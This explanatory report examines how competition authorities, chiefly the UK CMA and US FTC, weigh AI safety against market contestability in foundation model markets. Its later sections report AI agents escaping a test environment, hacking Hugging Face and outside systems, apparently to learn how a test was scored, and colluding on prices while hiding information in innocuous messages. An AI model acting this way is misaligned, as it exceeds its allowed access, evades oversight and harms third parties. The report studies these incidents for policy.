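# How competition authorities' studies of foundation models weigh AI safety against contestability

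## What is a foundation model market study, and what does it weigh?

A foundation model is an AI model, such as those inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that is trained on a very large and varied body of data and can serve many different tasks. Several competition authorities, the public bodies that pursue cartels and review mergers, have studied how firms make and sell these models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its review in May 2023, and authorities in the EU, France, South Korea, the United States, Canada, Japan and India have since published their own work.

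Competition authorities are responsible for competition and, in some cases, consumer protection, while AI safety belongs mostly to other parts of government. The two subjects still overlap, because competition policy affects how many firms can build a highly capable model, how many people can download one, and how far rival firms may work together on its dangers.

### What a developer needs

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the initial report of its review, describes how developers train a model. They break their data into tokens, which for text are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing, they repeatedly adjust the model's parameters until these capture how tokens tend to go together. The parameters, also known as weights, are numbers that hold what the model has learned. Developers may then fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully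 chosen dataset, either to specialise it, in law for example, or to steer it away from false, biased or harmful answers with the help of human feedback.

All this takes computing power, data, skilled staff and money. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers run hundreds or thousands of accelerator chips in parallel, usually graphics processing units. By the CMA's figures, Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter version of its LLaMA model on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for 21 days, while Microsoft and Nvidia needed 4,480 such chips and 90 days for a model with 530 billion parameters. The CMA also quotes estimates of about $1.3 million in computing costs for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $10 million for Google's PaLM. Those sums are tiny compared with what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, spend in 2026.

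A developer can build a data centre, use a public supercomputer or rent capacity from a cloud provider. Renting raises a competition concern because the largest cloud companies also develop models, so a young lab may be renting from a rival. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not sell the AI chips they design, and customers can use them only through those companies' clouds. Nvidia does sell its chips, but its widely used programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips.

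Some data is easy to get. C4, a cleaned collection of English web text, is public and about 750 gigabytes in size. In 2023, the CMA was still unsure whether labs would also come to need proprietary data. As for money, the FTC put the investment in three partnerships between cloud companies and labs at more than $20 billion. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), a policy brief by European Commission staff, lists similar inputs but separates chips, computing infrastructure and cloud capacity. This separation is useful because a different firm may lead in each.

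Developers also differ in whether they release a finished model's parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and outside customers typically send prompts to its servers and get answers back. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. The CMA uses the term "open-source" and notes that people use it in various ways. A release may include code and training data, and only in some cases the parameters too. The parameters matter most here because a small firm or a fraudster who has them can skip pre-training and go straight to fine-tuning.

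### Concentration and contestability

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or of an input the market needs. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Contestability is how easily new or smaller firms can enter a market and win customers from the leading firms. The two are easy to confuse, and two invented markets may help to show the difference.

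Suppose two coach companies split the traffic between two towns equally. The index is 50² + 50² = 5,000, which is very concentrated. But the market is contestable, because anyone can lease a coach and start a service next month, and nothing ties passengers to either company. If the two raise fares much, a third will enter. Now suppose a city has 1,000 taxis, each with its own owner and an equal share of the trade, and the council issues no new licences. The index is only 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, so the market is not concentrated, but it isn't contestable either, because no newcomer can enter however badly the existing owners behave.

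An authority therefore has to find out whether a newcomer can get chips, data, staff and money on terms close to the leaders', and whether customers can switch providers. It would learn rather little from only counting foundation model labs.

"Contestability" has a second meaning that can confuse readers of the UK documents. One of the government's principles for AI regulation is "contestability and redress", which concerns a person's ability to dispute a harmful decision by an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024) uses the economic sense, which concerns market entry, in the Commission's promise to keep these markets "competitive, contestable and fair".

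### What an authority can do with a study

In a market study, an authority examines how a whole market works and publishes its findings, but does not decide whether anyone broke the law. The authority's powers to demand evidence and to act afterwards vary between countries, and even within a single country.

In its current guidance, the UK's CMA (2026) distinguishes three tools for examining markets. A market review rests on the CMA's general review function in section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002. It has no statutory time limit, and firms give evidence voluntarily. In a market study, the CMA can compel information and must finish within 12 months. Neither tool lets it impose a remedy, meaning a duty or structural change that restores or protects competition. It can advise ministers, make recommendations to firms, open an enforcement case, refer the market for a market investigation, or accept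 binding promises from firms in place of that referral. Only a market investigation, which may last 18 months, or 24 in some cases, can end in orders.

By that classification, the UK's foundation model work is not a market study, as the law firm Bristows pointed out in *The CMA puts AI under the microscope* (2023). Bristows wrote that the CMA had made the "rare move" of relying on section 5 alone, which left it free of the usual deadlines and of any commitment to a particular outcome. The work is still a market study in the looser sense of an inquiry that makes findings without deciding a case.

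The FTC has a stronger instrument in Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer written questions even when it has no specific law enforcement purpose. Its staff used this power to obtain non-public documents from five companies, but they traded breadth for depth. FTC Commissioner Ferguson called the study "notably narrow in scope", and the staff state that their report is not a formal legal or economic analysis and does not assess illegal conduct. The CMA relied on voluntary engagement with more than 70 stakeholders. The two kinds of evidence may complement each other well enough on price or access, but voluntary evidence looks weaker on safety, since a lab has little reason to disclose its own near misses.

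A study can influence policy even if it is not binding. The UK government has committed to respond to CMA recommendations within 90 days, with a presumption that it will accept them unless it has compelling policy reasons to refuse.

In an enforcement case, unlike a market study, the authority accuses particular firms of breaking the law, for instance by fixing prices, and can fine them. In a merger review, it asks whether one transaction would substantially lessen competition. In 2024 the CMA opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection AI and into Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It had closed all three by January 2025.

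Safety regulators start from the risk and enforce duties that apply however competitive the market is. The draft EU AI Act, for example, would have imposed the same duties on a monopolist and a start-up. As the CMA summarised it in 2023, developers of foundation models would have had to ensure appropriate levels of predictability, safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", the ease with which people can correct a system.

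UK law connects the two fields in one way, by letting a minister intervene in certain markets cases on public-interest grounds. The minister can add grounds by order, but the only one the law currently specifies is national security. That ground might plausibly cover a model that helped people build weapons, but almost certainly not one that gave biased answers.

The main publications differ in standing and date. European Commission staff wrote its brief, drawing on calls for contributions, a workshop and interviews, and the Commission says the brief does not represent its own position. The FTC released its staff report on 17 January 2025, according to *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), by the regulatory news service MLex. The Competition Commission of India calls its project a market study. The exact dates and legal bases for South Korea, Canada, Japan and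 India remain unconfirmed, so the table gives only the month or year for these publications.

| Date | Authority and publication | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2023 | UK, CMA: initial report | General review function, section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002 |
| 11 and 16 April 2024 | UK, CMA: update paper, then technical update report | Continuation of the same review |
| 2024 | France, Autorité de la concurrence: study of generative AI | Inquiry on the authority's own initiative, opened in February 2024 |
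| 19 September 2024 | EU, European Commission: staff policy brief | None named; calls for contributions |
| 2024 | South Korea, Fair Trade Commission | Unconfirmed |
| 17 January 2025 | US, FTC: staff report on AI partnerships | Section 6(b) of the FTC Act |
| January 2025 | Canada, Competition Bureau | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Japan, Fair Trade Commission | Unconfirmed |
| October 2025 | India, Competition Commission of India: market study | Unconfirmed |

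### Four things people call safety

Competition authorities are most familiar with consumer harm, such as a chatbot giving its user false information or slipping in an advertisement that the user takes for neutral advice. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to hurt others, such as by committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or developing a weapon. Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its designers' intentions or human values, which can happen even when no user intends harm. The last risk is poor model security, which lets someone steal or tamper with the parameters and then run the system without the developer's safeguards.

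The CMA's 2023 list partly overlaps with these four. It includes misuse, misinformation, bias and misalignment. Misinformation and bias fall largely under consumer harm, as does much of the misuse, since the CMA's examples are scams and fraud. The list omits theft of the model, though the CMA presents the list as incomplete.

The distinctions matter because competition affects each kind differently. A buyer who can compare how often two chatbots make things up will prefer the more reliable one, and the CMA argues that better benchmarks would let customers push developers to improve. That pressure mostly fails to prevent misuse, because the victim of a scam is seldom the customer who paid for the model. It works partly against misalignment. Customers will abandon an agent that deletes their files, but they cannot easily spot one that behaves well only while its developers are testing it. For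 security, a lab has a commercial reason to keep its model's parameters from rivals, but each additional lab with a frontier model gives attackers another target.

The CMA's glossary defines "alignment" as the fine-tuning that makes a model behave as its users expect or prefer. A passage about alignment in a competition study may therefore be about how a chatbot responds to users and have no bearing on loss of control.

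### Two claims, five questions

Two claims about safety and competition need testing against the studies. One is that safety justifies having few frontier developers. Supporters can argue that a regulator can watch three labs more closely than thirty, that fewer labs means fewer copies of frontier models to steal, and that a lab with less competition has less reason to rush. But one lab's failure matters more when there are few others, and the argument obviously serves incumbents' interests. Contestability also complicates the claim, because three labs that fear a fourth entering the market may rush as much as ten would. Anyone who relies on the claim may therefore have to defend barriers to entry as well as a small number of firms.

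The other claim is that safety justifies cooperation between rivals. This can range from exchanging incident reports to a joint slowdown, in which labs agree to delay more capable models. Some cooperation already takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. A government could accept either claim without the other. For example, it could want ten labs and let them pool their incident reports, or tolerate having only three and forbid them to discuss release dates.

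Five questions help to establish where an authority stands on both.

1. Which kinds of safety does the authority name? If its only examples are misleading chatbots, its remarks about safety are evidence on consumer harm and on little else.
2. Does it treat them as its own task? In the launch document for its review, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA left artificial general intelligence and wider alignment issues to bodies better placed to address them. Leaving a subject to others is not the same as dismissing it.
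3. Does it accept safety as a reason for concentration? An authority may grant that safety rules raise the cost of entry without welcoming a market of few labs.
4. Does it address safety cooperation? A general warning against collusion does not tell two labs whether they may share the results of a dangerous-capability test.
5. What remedies does it favour? Cheaper access to computing power or support for open-weight models can change who controls a capable system, even when the authority had only prices and choice in mind.

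## What do the UK reports say about AI safety?

The CMA's initial report of September 2023 has 128 pages, and the section headed "AI safety and competition" fills about one of them. It appears in a late chapter on law and regulation, after the CMA has covered competition among developers, competition in other markets and consumer protection. In this section, the CMA makes the important admission that competition between labs may not produce enough safety.

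In paragraph 1.6, the CMA limits its review to the questions it was "mandated and best placed to address", and names safety, security, privacy, intellectual property and human rights as important issues that the government and other regulators were already considering. The CMA's press release of the same day, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, lists online safety and security as outside the review. Online safety in Britain usually means protecting people from harmful content on the internet, so it overlaps only slightly with the safety of frontier models.

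The government was about to host the first global summit on AI safety, and the CMA expected its findings, despite their narrow scope, to contribute to the wider debate about managing AI risks.

### Where competition may fall short

The CMA lists four safety concerns: misuse, misinformation, bias and misalignment. For misalignment, the most extreme of these, it cites Richard Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which argues that highly capable systems could learn to deceive their overseers and seek power. The CMA describes only milder harms in any detail, mainly scams, fraud and false information.

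In paragraph 6.47, the CMA says it expects consumer protection to help with some of these concerns. For the rest, it accepts that wider safety regulation may be necessary where markets do not produce the best results, for example because competition "has not resulted in sufficient investment into AI safety".

Economists would call this a market failure. The CMA does not explain how it arises, but an example with invented figures can illustrate the usual mechanism. Suppose a lab could spend £10 million on testing that would prevent £50 million of expected harm. Only £4 million of that harm would fall on the lab's own customers, who might pay that much more for a safer product. The other £46 million would fall on strangers, such as people whom fraudsters target with the model's help. The testing would bring society a net gain of £40 million, but the lab would spend £10 million to earn £4 million,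 so it would have no commercial reason to test. A regulator could solve this by requiring every lab to do the testing.

A monopolist that cared only about profit would make the same calculation, because the number of labs plays no part in this example. Competition makes the problem worse only under a further assumption, for instance that testing delays a launch by three months and a rival takes the customers in the meantime. The CMA wrote only that competition may fail to correct underinvestment in safety. Anyone using paragraph 6.47 to argue for fewer labs would need the stronger claim that competition causes the underinvestment, or a separate ground such as the risk of theft.

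The CMA also accepts that regulation may have to balance conflicting policy aims, and gives open-source models as an example. These may be important for competition, but the CMA recognises that criminals can get hold of them more easily and use them to make scams more convincing. It adds that consistent quality control and safety measures are hard to maintain for open-source models. This is because the developer of a closed model can correct a fault on its own servers or block an abusive customer, while an open-source developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

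In paragraph 6.50, however, the CMA argues that regulation should be proportionate and aimed at identified risks, because overly burdensome rules may hold back competition and innovation. At worst, such rules "may lead to concentration" and become a barrier to entry. The compulsory testing in the example above could have this effect, because a fixed cost of £10 million is trivial for a lab with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Whether safety rules protect large firms in practice depends on how legislators write them.

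The CMA accepts that the market may provide too little safety and that the obvious remedy may reduce competition. I think most economists would agree with both points. The difficulty is deciding what to do when safety and competition conflict.

### What the CMA left open

The CMA offers no test for that case in its section on safety. It says a detailed assessment of how these policies interact was beyond the scope of the review, and asks only that they develop in a "joined-up way". The closest it comes to a test is advising that rules should be proportionate and targeted.

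A ban on releasing the parameters of any model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen would reduce misuse, but it would also deprive small firms of a free input. A minister considering such a ban would learn from the initial report that both effects matter. A usable test would have to go further and specify how likely and how severe the harm must be, whether a milder rule would do nearly as well, and whether the lab or the government bears the burden of proof.

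The CMA's discussion of cooperation has a similar gap. The CMA describes the voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House in July 2023, which included internal and external security testing, investment in cybersecurity, public reporting of what models can and cannot do, and sharing information on managing risks. It then describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose four founders compete directly with one another. The Forum works on safety research and best practice. It also aims to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics, civil society and companies, and to support uses of AI that address problems such as climate change. In paragraph 6.44 the CMA welcomes industry action to make models safe.

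Some of this action involves rivals exchanging information. When labs discuss a dangerous capability, one of them may learn what another is building or when it will be ready. In its passage on industry initiatives, the CMA neither warns about this nor offers any assurance. A lab's lawyer could cite the passage as a sign of goodwill, but a general welcome would hardly protect the lab if the exchange went too far.

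The CMA recommends continued investment in resources and institutions that would let more people study and scrutinise foundation models, including ways for various regulators to audit them. This recommendation is modest, but it is probably the most useful safety idea in the chapter. This kind of outside scrutiny needs neither a concentrated market nor an agreement between rivals, so it largely avoids the conflict between safety and contestability.

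### From seven principles to six

The 2023 review mainly produced draft principles for how these markets should develop. They are not binding on their own, but the CMA said they would inform its approach to AI, including under the digital markets powers that Parliament was then debating. Its April 2024 update paper confirmed a final list of six principles, which no longer includes flexibility as a separate principle. The CMA probably merged it into choice, since a customer who cannot switch has little choice.

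| Principle | What the 2023 draft asked for | Final list | Likely effect on safety (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the outputs that consumers receive | Kept | A reason to test products, mainly for harm to consumers |
| Access | Firms can keep obtaining key inputs without unnecessary restrictions | Kept | More firms can train capable models |
| Diversity | A lasting mix of business models, both open and closed | Kept | Open-weight models stay available to honest and malicious users |
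| Choice | Businesses have enough options to decide how to use models | Kept | Little direct effect |
| Flexibility | Customers can switch models or use several | No longer separate | Customers can leave a model that serves them badly |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive favouring of a firm's own products, tying or bundling | Kept | Little direct effect |
| Transparency | Consumers and businesses learn the risks and limits of generated content | Kept | Product faults come to light, dangerous capabilities perhaps not |

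Of the CMA's seven draft principles, accountability and transparency come closest to safety. Both concern what a model produces for the people and businesses that use it. None of the seven covers testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting a model's parameters from theft or delaying a release that a lab cannot make safe. The CMA had said that it was writing a competition and consumer code, so these omissions are less odd than they would be in a safety code.

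### What changed in April 2024

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), the longer companion to the update paper, has a more worried tone about competition. The CMA identifies three linked risks to competition. Firms that control critical inputs may withhold them from challengers, powerful incumbents may distort the choice of AI services, and partnerships may strengthen existing positions of market power. The 2023 report had a section on AI safety and competition, but the update has no section under that name.

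The CMA does mention safety in a short passage on regulation, where it notes that several governments and regulators, including the UK government, had agreed principles or set out obligations to make AI safer. It describes its own principles as a complement to the government's approach, focused on markets that work well for competition and consumers. This keeps the division of labour from the initial report. The CMA was also watching the White House's executive order on AI, the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's safety summit in November 2023.

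In the update, the CMA used a Stanford University database to count more than 120 foundation models released publicly between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the total to over 330. Of the new models, 52 were open-source and 21 were closed or limited. The CMA calls open-source models "an important force for competition and innovation". The counts suggest a healthy balance, but they don't distinguish small specialist models from frontier ones, and GPT-4, still widely regarded as a leader, was closed.

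The CMA also reported that developers were making models small enough to run on a laptop. Stability AI had released several with three billion parameters, and Microsoft claimed that its Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, beat a Llama 2 model with 70 billion on some tests of coding and common-sense reasoning. Small models help competition because a firm with a small budget can deploy them without renting cloud capacity. They also make misuse harder for developers to detect, because they can run on a user's own laptop instead of the developer's servers.

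Partnerships receive far more space. The CMA identified over 90 since 2019 between six large companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia) and firms that develop models, deploy them or supply tools for them. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. Some gave a lab computing power, others gave one side access to the other's data, and others placed a lab's models on a large company's cloud platform. Often, several of the six had invested in or partnered with the same firm.

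The CMA counts it as a benefit that these partnerships may help developers bring models to market faster, but warns that incumbents may use them to "quash competitive threats". For frontier risk, speed has drawbacks as well as benefits, because a lab that launches sooner may have had less time for testing. The passage on partnerships covers innovation, efficiency and market power, but does not mention that possibility.

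### AI agents and consumer law

By 2026 the CMA had turned much of its attention to AI agents, which pursue a goal for a user by planning and taking steps across several services, such as comparing offers and making a payment. In DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the ministers for technology and business asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report their progress every year. The CMA was one of the 19, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026), which also mentions guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that suit AI products, and the potential of synthetic data. None of those requests would give the CMA a role in checking frontier models.

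In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It might steer its user towards products that earn more for a business but suit the user less, and the more information it has about the user, the harder the steering may be to notice. Such an agent could be doing exactly what its supplier wants, which is almost the reverse of the misalignment the CMA described in 2023, when it worried that a model might depart from its designers' intentions. In a passage on over-reliance, the 2026 paper uses "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between an agent's actions and the consumer's preferences.

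The other risks in the paper include costly errors, biased decisions, customers who can't take their data to another supplier, and weak security. The CMA also discusses collusion between pricing agents, which it covers at more length in its blog post *AI and collusion* (2026). The post cites simulations in which agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. It also cites an experiment in which agents were told not to share sensitive information directly and learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. People who work on AI safety worry about the same behaviour because agents that can pass secret messages are hard to oversee, while the CMA worries that such agents could raise prices. Both fields are studying the same failure, which I find more promising than any general statement about balance.

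The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a firm is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. The firm should test the agent before deploying it, monitor its performance, have people check its decisions and correct problems quickly, such as a refund agent that repeatedly fails to apply the firm's extended returns policy. A firm that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

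The arrival of personal agents made the matter more urgent. The CMA works with the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October the four published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to these products. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026, letter page). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He finds the letter's focus on consumer harm understandable, and urges the government to take its own position on agents that use public services for citizens.

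Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) wrote that suppliers must design their agents around customers' "safety, security and interests", and must keep doing so. The CMA reasons that a supplier will always know far more than its customers about how an agent works and what might go wrong, so the supplier has to understand those risks and act on them. Customers need clear information about how much access and autonomy they are giving the agent, and easy ways to control both. Meta had told the CMA of its plans several weeks before the launch and, after they talked, changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA is still talking to Meta and will review how Muse works in practice.

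The UK reports address safety through consumer law, so the protection they describe covers roughly what that law covers. The CMA has an obvious interest if a personal agent misreads an instruction and spends its owner's savings. But if the owner tells the agent to break into a hospital's computers, the victims are not the supplier's customers, and rules on fair terms and clear information do very little for them.

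### The five questions for the UK

The kinds of safety the CMA names have changed over time. Its 2023 list included misalignment in the sense safety researchers use. Its 2026 work on agents deals mostly with consumer harm, but also covers data security and collusion between pricing systems. Readers looking for the CMA's view of severe misuse or loss of control still have to rely on the few lines it wrote in 2023.

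The CMA addresses AI safety only where consumer or competition law gives it a role. Leaving the rest to the government was reasonable for a body with limited legal powers, but it works only if someone else addresses it. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement on AI safeguards, partly through its G20 presidency in 2027, before it introduces dedicated legislation. The UK therefore still has no dedicated law establishing the wider safety regulation that the CMA thought might be necessary in 2023.

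The CMA's reasoning leans against treating safety as a reason for concentration. In the technical update, it argues that diversity and choice make the economy more resilient, since finance, healthcare, defence and other sectors could otherwise depend on a handful of firms. If most British banks ran on one model, a single flaw could affect them all. This is a safety argument for having several developers, but it covers only failures that many users share. Having several developers does not stop one of them from releasing a dangerous model. In the same paragraph, the CMA calls for "sharp-edged competition", including between the largest incumbents, but does not discuss there whether sharper rivalry might tempt labs to test less.

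The CMA appears to have said nothing publicly about what rival labs may do together for safety, or about a joint slowdown, beyond its general welcome for industry action in 2023. In a blog post on collusion, it tells businesses not to share competitively sensitive information with rivals, whether directly or through an intermediary. It defines this as information that reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy. By that definition, a lab that explains to its rivals how an attacker got past a safeguard is probably revealing little of commercial value, but one that tells them its next model will finish safety testing in March has more or less announced its launch date. The post is about pricing, though, and labs have to work out such cases for themselves.

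The CMA mostly favours remedies that help firms to enter and customers to leave. It can't impose them through a review, but its principles support access to inputs, a mix of open and closed models, and freedom to switch. *Agentic AI and consumers* adds that people should be able to move their data and preferences from one agent to another. It also calls for secure digital identity, because agents that act for people need a reliable way to prove their authority, and weak identity systems would invite fraud. Here the CMA attaches a security condition to a measure that opens the market. The draft principle on access could allow a similar condition for frontier models, since it opposes only "unnecessary restrictions", and a safety check before a lab rents a very large cluster of chips might well count as necessary.

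## How does the US Federal Trade Commission deal with AI safety?

Unlike the CMA, the FTC required companies to provide evidence. In January 2024 it ordered two leading labs and the three cloud companies that had invested in them to answer questions about their partnerships. None of the questions mentioned safety. But in a 2026 consumer protection investigation of the same two labs, the agency demanded documents about safety incidents.

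### The study of three partnerships

The FTC staff report of January 2025 covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The agency chose these three because, according to press reports, they were the largest of their kind. Its orders under section 6(b) required the five companies to hand over their agreements and explain the reasons for them. They also had to describe any influence over their partner's decisions and supply internal analyses of the deals' effects. The companies sent material until September 2024.

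The investments that the companies and the press had made public add up to $24.3 billion.

| Partnership | Investment | What the lab agreed to spend on its partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore flows back to the investor. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that it risked little because it could use or resell any capacity its partner could no longer pay for.

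The cloud companies also gained equity, a share of revenue and varying degrees of influence. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Some partnership terms tied labs to their investors. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, a parity clause barred the lab from releasing a new model itself before it was available on the partner's cloud.

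The labs received computing power at a discount, and Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. Other developers could not get enough computing power, and in 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed it for short periods.

Staff and information also moved between the companies. In at least one partnership, engineers worked inside the other company's teams, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology and intellectual property. Cloud companies saw model specifications, development methods and weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Because all three cloud companies also develop models, FTC staff warn that the companies could use what they learn to compete with the labs they fund.

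### Where safety appears in the report

The word "safety" occurs once in the body of the report, in a quotation on page 18. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a company spokesperson promised regular stakeholder meetings to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". The FTC staff quote this in a passage on board control, where they also note that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI. They do not discuss what the collaboration on safety involved.

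Words related to safety appear a little more often, mostly with a commercial meaning. "Security" mostly refers to something cloud providers sell to business customers. In its orders, the FTC asked about "governance or oversight rights", with board seats as the example. Staff write that developers want models to be fast and good "while reducing harm and errors", and use "aligned" in much the same sense as the CMA's glossary. A footnote cites Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* only to support the point that models and training methods are valuable intellectual property.

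The readable text does not discuss safety teams, such as whether one can delay a launch, or describe any safety terms in the contracts, or give safety as a reason for any of the deals. The last omission is the most informative, because the FTC ordered each company to explain every strategic reason it had discussed. The reasons staff quote are large cloud contracts, better chips, association with a leading brand and a chance to learn how frontier models are made.

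FTC staff redacted many details of the contracts to protect trade secrets, so the redacted text could still include a safety clause. The report is good evidence of what the staff chose to discuss, but much weaker evidence of what the companies agreed to.

Some of the commercial terms could affect safety anyway. A lab that worries about misuse may want to offer a new model first on its own service, to a few customers it can monitor. Depending on how the contract defines a release, a parity clause could force the lab to launch on its partner's much larger platform at the same time. The staff treat the clause only as a restriction that favours the cloud company.

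Similarly, some partnerships let the cloud company test or sell the lab's core technology. The technology could then be stolen from either company, although a large cloud company may protect it better than a young lab can. The staff's only concern about this access is that it could give the cloud company an edge over competitors.

### What Ferguson and Holyoak rejected

Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but dissented from its Section 5, and each joined the other's statement. In Section 5, the staff consider how the partnerships might limit access to chips and talent, make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies an information advantage.

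*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) called this speculation. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He had a point, given the limits the staff set on their own report. He accepted the factual account of the deals, which he thought Congress and the public deserved to see.

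Ferguson warned that the Commission could rush to regulate AI and "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle", or drive its development to hostile countries. He also warned that large technology companies could control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat. He did not mention any danger from the models themselves.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, came closer to the subject of AI safety by raising a concern about free speech. She noted that some of these firms had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI, probably including the voluntary safety commitments of July 2023. She wanted the agency to consider whether contracts between the companies turned such commitments into design requirements that "restrict free speech". She might therefore regard a contract requiring a model to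 refuse certain requests as possible censorship, even if a safety regulator considered the refusals a safeguard.

Ferguson's objections matter more now that he chairs the FTC. He has told readers to ignore Section 5, the part of the report that an advocate of remedies would most want to cite.

### What became of the staff posts

FTC staff warned in *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* (2023) that a handful of firms could use their control of essential inputs to "dampen or distort competition". The post also warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, according to *Generating Scrutiny* by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. A firm using these tactics releases a model openly to attract users and restricts it once they depend on it.

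In July 2024, Khan told start-up founders in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* that open-weight models could promote competition and lower barriers to entry. The same month, her staff published *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, a post that discussed risks as well as benefits. In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*, Jung quoted the post's statement that models running on a consumer's own device improve "privacy, security, and auditability". He added that the lower costs and barriers also bring risks. The staff post seems to come closer to weighing safety against openness than anything in the partnership study.

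The FTC has removed at least three posts on AI from Lina Khan's time as chair from its website, including the one on open-weight models, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Common Dreams reports in *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* that the agency gave no explanation.

The open-weight post therefore cannot be treated as the FTC's current position, but its unexplained removal does not prove that the agency has turned against open-weight models. The 2023 post is not among the removed titles that the two outlets name, and its main concern has outlasted Khan's tenure. The law firm Proskauer writes in *FTC Focus* that the current leadership still pays attention to who controls chips, cloud capacity, data, energy and skilled staff.

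One of the deleted posts was titled *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*. In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into the same subject.

### The investigation of 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. By then, several companies had admitted that their agents had exceeded human instructions and hacked outside websites, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

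In the best-known case, models in an OpenAI security test escaped their closed environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

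Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The FTC has not explained why it opened the investigation, but the incidents have clearly shaped what the agency is asking for.

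On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency also intends to ask METR for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It has not accused any of these companies of breaking the law.

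The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits "to consumers or to competition" do not outweigh.

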